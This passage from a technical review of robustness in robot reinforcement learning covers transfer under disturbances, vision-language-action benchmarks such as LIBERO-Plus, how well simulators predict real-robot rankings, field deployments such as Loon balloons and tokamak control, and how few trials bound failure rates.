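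In RobustRLlib's hopper tests, by contrast, the policy trained against false readings also did best against disturbed commands. The hopper's input is a short list of joint angles and speeds instead of an image, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that adversarial training neither always helps nor always harms robustness to other disturbances.

### Transfer when the data come from another robot

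A policy trained on a fixed dataset can't be exposed to new disturbances during training. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a designer has little data from the target robot and plenty from a similar one, such as a robot whose joints have a smaller range. Existing methods correct for the difference between the two robots but assume that the target robot won't change. One of these methods, IGDF, lost 41% of its score on a simulated hopper under a medium change in the joints and 72% under a large one. The losses were greater with only a tenth of the target data.

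DROCO trains several models of the target robot. When it learns from another robot's data, it predicts the next state with each model and moves the estimated value towards the lowest value among the predictions. It uses the ordinary update for data from the target robot. DROCO is therefore cautious only with the other robot's data, and most cautious where the models' predictions differ.

DROCO's scores on the unchanged target robot totalled 1,105 across 16 datasets, compared with 970 for OTDF, the best earlier method. Qiao and colleagues then changed the target robot. The next table gives results for policies trained on one HalfCheetah dataset, in which the other robot differed only in its joint range.

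| Test on the target robot | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no change | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Loss under a mild change in joint range | 19.3% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Loss under a mild change in body shape | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Loss under the strongest adversarial change | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

DROCO's score fell about twice as much when the body shape changed as when the joint range did. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained no change in body shape. A "mild" change in shape may also be harder to handle than a "mild" change in joint range. Part of DROCO's robustness still carried over. It scored about 39 after the change in body shape, while OTDF scored about 30 despite starting 12 points higher.

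### Pretrained robot policies

The third group places its hopes in vision-language-action models, such as π0.5, the model in RobustRLlib's battery-insertion test. Developers start from networks pretrained on large collections of images, text or robot recordings, and most then train them to imitate demonstrations instead of using reinforcement learning. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time.

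*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned these tasks into 10,030 variants by changing one of seven things: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official protocol is to train a policy only on the standard demonstrations and test it once on each variant.

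Fei and colleagues tested ten models. Moving the camera cut the success rate of π0, a widely used model, from 94% to 16%, and changing the arm's starting pose cut it to 7%. Changes in lighting and background did much less harm to the better models.

Several later policies do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated one that succeeded in 96.8% of the standard tasks and 80.0% of the variants, without training on the variants. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) represents movements in a local frame of reference instead of fixed room coordinates, so that similar movements have similar representations across viewpoints and starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above π0.5, the strongest policy it was compared with. The table shows success rates for five of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT is the 2025 model that Fei and colleagues also retrained on more than 20,000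 demonstrations with altered conditions.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | *RoboSeed* | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 65.7% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 60.8% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
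| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 94.1% |

Each kind of change has more than a thousand variants, so chance accounts for only two or three points of any figure. Policies mostly handle changes in lighting and background, but some otherwise strong policies still fail when the camera or starting pose changes. The most extreme case is a model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which lost less than two points each to changes in lighting, background and image noise, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

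Geometry explains much of this pattern. A brighter lamp doesn't change which movement reaches the cup, but if the camera moves, a policy that maps image positions directly to movements will reach for the wrong place. Retraining on altered demonstrations nearly solved the camera problem for OpenVLA-OFT but barely helped with the starting pose. *ΔWAM* shows that the pose problem can be overcome, but it has trouble with moved cameras and with rearranged objects, where it succeeds only 58.4% of the time.

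### Insensitivity that looks like robustness

Some of the apparent robustness to reworded instructions comes from policies ignoring the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT coped well with rewording, but its success rate on one of the four groups of tasks also hardly changed when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models tended to pick up the soup anyway, and success fell almost to zero.

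A better explanation for the resistance to lighting changes is that several models have a second camera on the arm's wrist, which sees the object from close up. With the main camera blacked out, three of these models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks.

Fei and colleagues also combined pairs of changes. Their measure of interaction was negative throughout, meaning two changes together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. For example, if a moved camera leaves 60% of the original successes and image noise leaves 80%, independent effects would leave 48%, but a negative interaction leaves fewer. Results on each change separately therefore overstate how well a policy will do in a building where several things differ at once.

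### What robust post-training adds

Designers can use robust reinforcement learning to try to close gaps left by pretraining. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one penalty to PPO for sensitivity to small changes in the image and another for large changes in the policy's average action from one update to the next. The paper compares this method with OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation, and RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning without these penalties.

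| LIBERO test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of image change, average | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Noise in the commands, average of three levels | 53.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% |
| Rotated image and noisy commands | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

A version that raised the noise gradually during training reached 82.1% on the combined test. The other gains are small. RobustVLA was post-trained with disturbed images and commands, so these results mostly measure protection against disturbances like those in its training. Reinforcement learning for reward alone seems to add no general robustness, since RIPT-VLA, which was trained this way, scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

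### When to expect transfer

Robustness is most likely to carry over when the new condition affects the machine much as the training disturbance did and calls for the same response. Training with forces prepared a pendulum for new masses, and the careful gait would work on a wetter floor. The training disturbance also has to vary in size, or the policy may lose its robustness to smaller and larger ones. When the new condition calls for a different response, as foam does, more training on the old disturbance won't help and may reinforce the wrong response. Broad pretraining handles changes that don't affect the correct movement, such as lighting, more reliably than changes that do.

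To test this directly, engineers could train copies of one policy with the same algorithm and amount of training, each against one kind of disturbance: forces, false sensor readings, delayed commands or changed masses. They would first set the size of each disturbance to halve an ordinary policy's return, because otherwise poor performance under a harder disturbance would look like a failure to transfer. After training, they would test every copy against every disturbance.

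Suppose that when commands are late, the copy trained on late commands keeps 80% of its return, the copy trained on forces keeps 65%, and the ordinary policy keeps 50%. Training on forces then gives half as much protection as training on late commands, (65 − 50) / (80 − 50). If worst-case training improves generalisation, this fraction should be well above zero for most pairs of disturbances. If it protects only against the disturbance used in training, the fraction should be near zero, or negative where the training does harm. The engineers could also run the same tests on a broadly pretrained policy that has had no robust training. If supporters of broad pretraining are right, that policy should lose little return under any of the disturbances.

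## Do simulator results hold on real machines?

Learning a stable two-legged gait on a real robot would take months of continuous operation, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), so engineers train in simulators. Researchers disagree about whether engineers can also use simulators to choose which trained controller to install. Some score controllers in a simulator with deliberately disturbed physics and expect the ranking to hold on hardware. Chen and colleagues suggest that the methods in RobustRLlib could reduce manual trial and error before deployment. Others object that simulators leave out the effects that make real machines fail, and that disturbing the simulated effects won't add the missing ones.

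Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, argue that randomised physics, more faithful simulators and adversarial tests do not guarantee good performance on the robot. Late in training, a humanoid's reward levels off but keeps fluctuating, and many saved versions of the policy look about equally good in simulation. Engineers usually try several on the robot and keep the best. Khor and Weng instead rank the versions by their worst average performance over all distributions within a given KL distance of the simulated results. They report that this worked in laboratory tests, and claim to prove that it ranks policies at least as well as the simulated average.

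The worst-case score does not always rank gaits correctly. In the dry-floor example, a KL radius of 0.5 lowers the fast gait's value to about 5 and leaves the careful gait's at 6, so the worst-case score ranks the careful gait first. But if the simulator is right and the real floor is dry, the fast gait is better, and the plain average ranks it first.

### Scoring a simulator's ranking

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) measures agreement by the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results, which is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line. A simulator can therefore underestimate every policy and still score 1. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks, so it treats all swaps of neighbouring policies alike. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which also accounts for how much a wrong ranking matters.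 For each policy, MMRV takes the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps across policies.

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 58% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the ranks of the last two, the Spearman correlation is 0.5 and the MMRV is 1.3 percentage points. If it swaps the first two instead, the correlation is still 0.5, but the MMRV is 20 percentage points, and a designer who chose the simulator's top-ranked policy would install one that fails four times as often as the best.

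### Four controllers on a four-legged robot

*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboGauge, a test for controllers trained in another simulator. It varies friction, payload, motor delay and sensor noise on seven kinds of terrain. For each combination, it finds the hardest level at which the robot reaches its goal in more than 80% of runs, and scores how well the robot moves at that level. The score averages only the lower half of the results for each kind of manoeuvre, so good results on easy commands don't offset bad ones on hard commands.

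They then ran their own controller and three earlier ones on a Unitree Go2 robot.

| Controller | Simulator score | Sideways pulls survived | Stairs survived | 30 cm obstacle climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.671 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

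The simulator ranks the controllers in the same order as the real pull tests, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. On the stairs, CTS and HIM swap places and the correlation is 0.93. That figure depends mostly on the leading controller, since the correlation among the other three is only 0.44. The 85 also appears to count steps of a staircase, not separate trials, so the difference between 18 and 24 may mean little.

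Real tests can also rank controllers differently from each other, in which case no single simulator score can match both rankings. The robot's built-in controller, which has no simulator score, survived only 5 of the 20 pulls, fewer than any other controller, but climbed all 85 steps.

### Robot arms and humanoids that handle objects

Most other comparisons involve policies that learn to handle objects by imitating demonstrations. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs the robot's real surroundings in simulation and runs the same policies in the reconstruction and on the robot. *WorldComposer* (2026) compares four types of policy at several levels of difficulty. *X2Real* (2026) tests one policy, trained only on real demonstrations, on many tasks. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares three humanoid policies using 20 simulated and 10 real trials per task.

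| Study | Compared | Agreement between simulator and robot |
|---|---|---|
| *DREAM* | 3 policies, 2 tasks | Pearson 0.98 and 0.99, MMRV of 0 |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 types of policy, 3 tasks | Pearson 0.91 |
| *X2Real*, general manipulation | 1 policy | Pearson 0.96 |
| *X2Real*, all tasks | 1 policy | Pearson 0.74 |
| *LocoManiLab* | 3 policies, 3 tasks on hardware | Same overall order, differences on single tasks |

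These figures support simulators less strongly than they appear to. A random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six. A correlation across tasks can be high simply because the same tasks are hard in simulation and on hardware, which doesn't help a designer choose between policies. *LocoManiLab* trained its policies separately for simulation and hardware, so it compared types of policy rather than the same trained networks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its ranking on hardware with one task and three policies, two of which succeeded.

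The ranking measured on real machines is also uncertain. If one policy truly succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, the worse policy will do at least as well as the better one in about 22% of comparisons with ten trials each. Even a perfect simulator would therefore seem wrong fairly often.

Absolute success rates carry over to real robots less well than rankings do. In *DREAM*, success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than in reality, whereas in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the learned simulator than on the robot. A designer therefore can't take a robot's failure rate directly from a simulator.

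### Balloons, plasma and racing drones

Three projects between 2019 and 2023 took controllers trained in simulation beyond ordinary robot tests. They relied on recorded data to give their simulators realistic variation or errors, and none planned for a worst case.

Loon, a sister company of Google, provided internet access from high-altitude balloons. A balloon can only rise, sink or hold its height, so it stays near a target by finding winds that blow the right way. Wind records are sparse, and forecasts are often wrong. Bellemare and colleagues added random noise to the wind data, which exposed the controller to a range of plausible winds (Osprey, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*). Loon's engineers also placed a safety layer around the trained controller.

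*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes a 39-day test of Loon's balloons over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of the target more often than Loon's conventional controller and used less power. Loon then used it in normal operations until the company closed in 2021. AI Business reports that the learned controller kept balloons within range 55.1% of the time on average, compared with 40.5% for the conventional one, but these appear to be simulation results.

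Candido reports no failures, but Osprey thinks unusual winds probably helped during the test and that the system might struggle away from the equator. The system is also no longer the best controller in simulation. The planning method in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) kept simulated balloons in range for up to 24% longer.

In a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor, magnetic coils hold a hot plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network to command all 19 control coils of a Swiss tokamak 10,000 times a second. They measured the machine's delays and sensor noise and added both to the simulator. They varied plasma resistance and pressure only within ranges found in earlier experiments. The simulator was known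 to be inaccurate in some conditions, so they penalised the policy for reaching those conditions and ended the training episode.

The controller worked on the real machine without further training. In the basic test, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape, well within the accuracy targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Some quantities settled slightly away from their desired values. Degrave and colleagues suggest that giving the controller memory might remove these errors, but warn that such a controller could become too specialised to the simulator. The power supplies could also get stuck at zero when a current changed direction, so the engineers added a penalty for currents near zero, and the controller learned to cross zero with a higher voltage.

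Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used real flight data to correct their simulator instead of randomising the drone's physics. They flew a simulation-trained policy around the real track for about 50 seconds, measured where its movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added models of those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, their policy finished in every setting, while a policy trained with domain randomisation could not complete a single lap.

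Their drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. If we treat the races as equal and independent, a 95% interval for its chance of winning runs from 39% to 79%, so the races alone do not prove that it was better than the champions, although it did set the fastest time. Kaufmann and colleagues fitted their corrections to one track, and they warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes. Guido de Croon, in a commentary summarised by Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, adds that it would also have to handle wind and less clearly marked gates.

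### Field tests in 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues also took their four-legged robot outdoors onto sand, ice, slopes and uneven ground, where it completed every trial. They do not give the number of trials, so the 100% success rate is hard to interpret. *Booster Lab* (2026) compares a humanoid's hip and knee movements in simulation and on the real robot, and finds similar patterns when it walks at 0.6 metres per second and runs at 2.0. However, a simulated robot and a real one can move alike on a good floor and still fall for different reasons.

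Simulation can rank two methods correctly without showing how badly one of them will fail on a real robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares domain randomisation with a method that disturbs the simulated joint torques, using a humanoid called TOCABI. In a simulated test of the sim-to-real gap, the success rate dropped by 4.6% with domain randomisation and 1.3% with the new method. On an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, the real robot performed about equally well with either. On a gym mat 6 cm thick, it fell with every domain-randomised policy but walked across with every policy trained by the new method.

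Motors are another common source of error. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) tested a small boat that collects floating waste. They ran it under 14 matched sets of disturbances, in simulation and on the water. The boat reached its targets to within centimetres, and the main loss of performance came from an inaccurate model of its thrusters. For example, measurements of the motor signals showed that the boat's software limited how quickly the thrust could change.

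Simulators can also predict problems that do not occur on the real machine. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), the body of a four-legged robot with an arm shook in both simulation and reality when the arm was raised. With the arm lowered, a persistent oscillation appeared only in simulation.

Engineers can reduce such errors with data from the robot. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) fits a correction to the simulated motors until simulated and recorded movements have similar distributions, then continues training in the corrected simulator. This improved how a real Go2 walked.

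### Searching for disturbances that topple a robust robot

A robot may pass many random tests because such tests rarely produce a harmful sequence of disturbances. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained an adversary to find such sequences for the four-legged ANYmal robot. They limited the adversary to disturbances the robot could plausibly meet, and trained it to cause falls rather than just lower the reward.

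The first experiments used a simple walking policy in simulation. Four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary, using pushes within the same force limit, made the robot fall every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics made it fall, though each had five minutes and could alter some of its speed commands as well as push it.

The more important test used a controller that had helped win a 2021 underground robotics competition and rarely failed in the field. The adversary could alter the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3°, change its speed commands and push its feet slightly. Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance could make the robot fall, but any two kinds combined could. An orientation error of 3° is plausible, since the robot's own estimates were off by almost that much on flat indoor ground.

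Shi and colleagues then repeated an attack on the real robot, using only false orientation estimates and altered commands. The robot lost its balance, as it had in simulation. When they reduced the orientation error to 2°, it stayed upright both in simulation and in reality. In this case, the weakness was present in the simulator, but random testing had failed to reveal it.

They retrained the controller in simulation with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. New adversaries could not topple the retrained robot, in simulation or in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Retraining barely affected ordinary walking, changing the average error in following speed commands by at most 0.008 metres per second on any terrain. The retrained robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost balance with the original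 controller.

### What a few successful trials can show

Most hardware results in this field, including GRAM's and SPiDR's, come from five or ten trials per condition. Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without failing. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For five trials, p is about 0.45, because a robot that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

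| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n, so showing that it fails in at most 1% of trials takes about 300 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the same claim requires 473 trials in total. A robot that barely meets the standard, with a true failure rate of 1%, has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even a robot that fails on average once in a thousand trials has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in that test.

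The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the conditions of use. Shi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with standard pushes, which support a failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for pushes of that kind. The adversary could topple the same robot every time.
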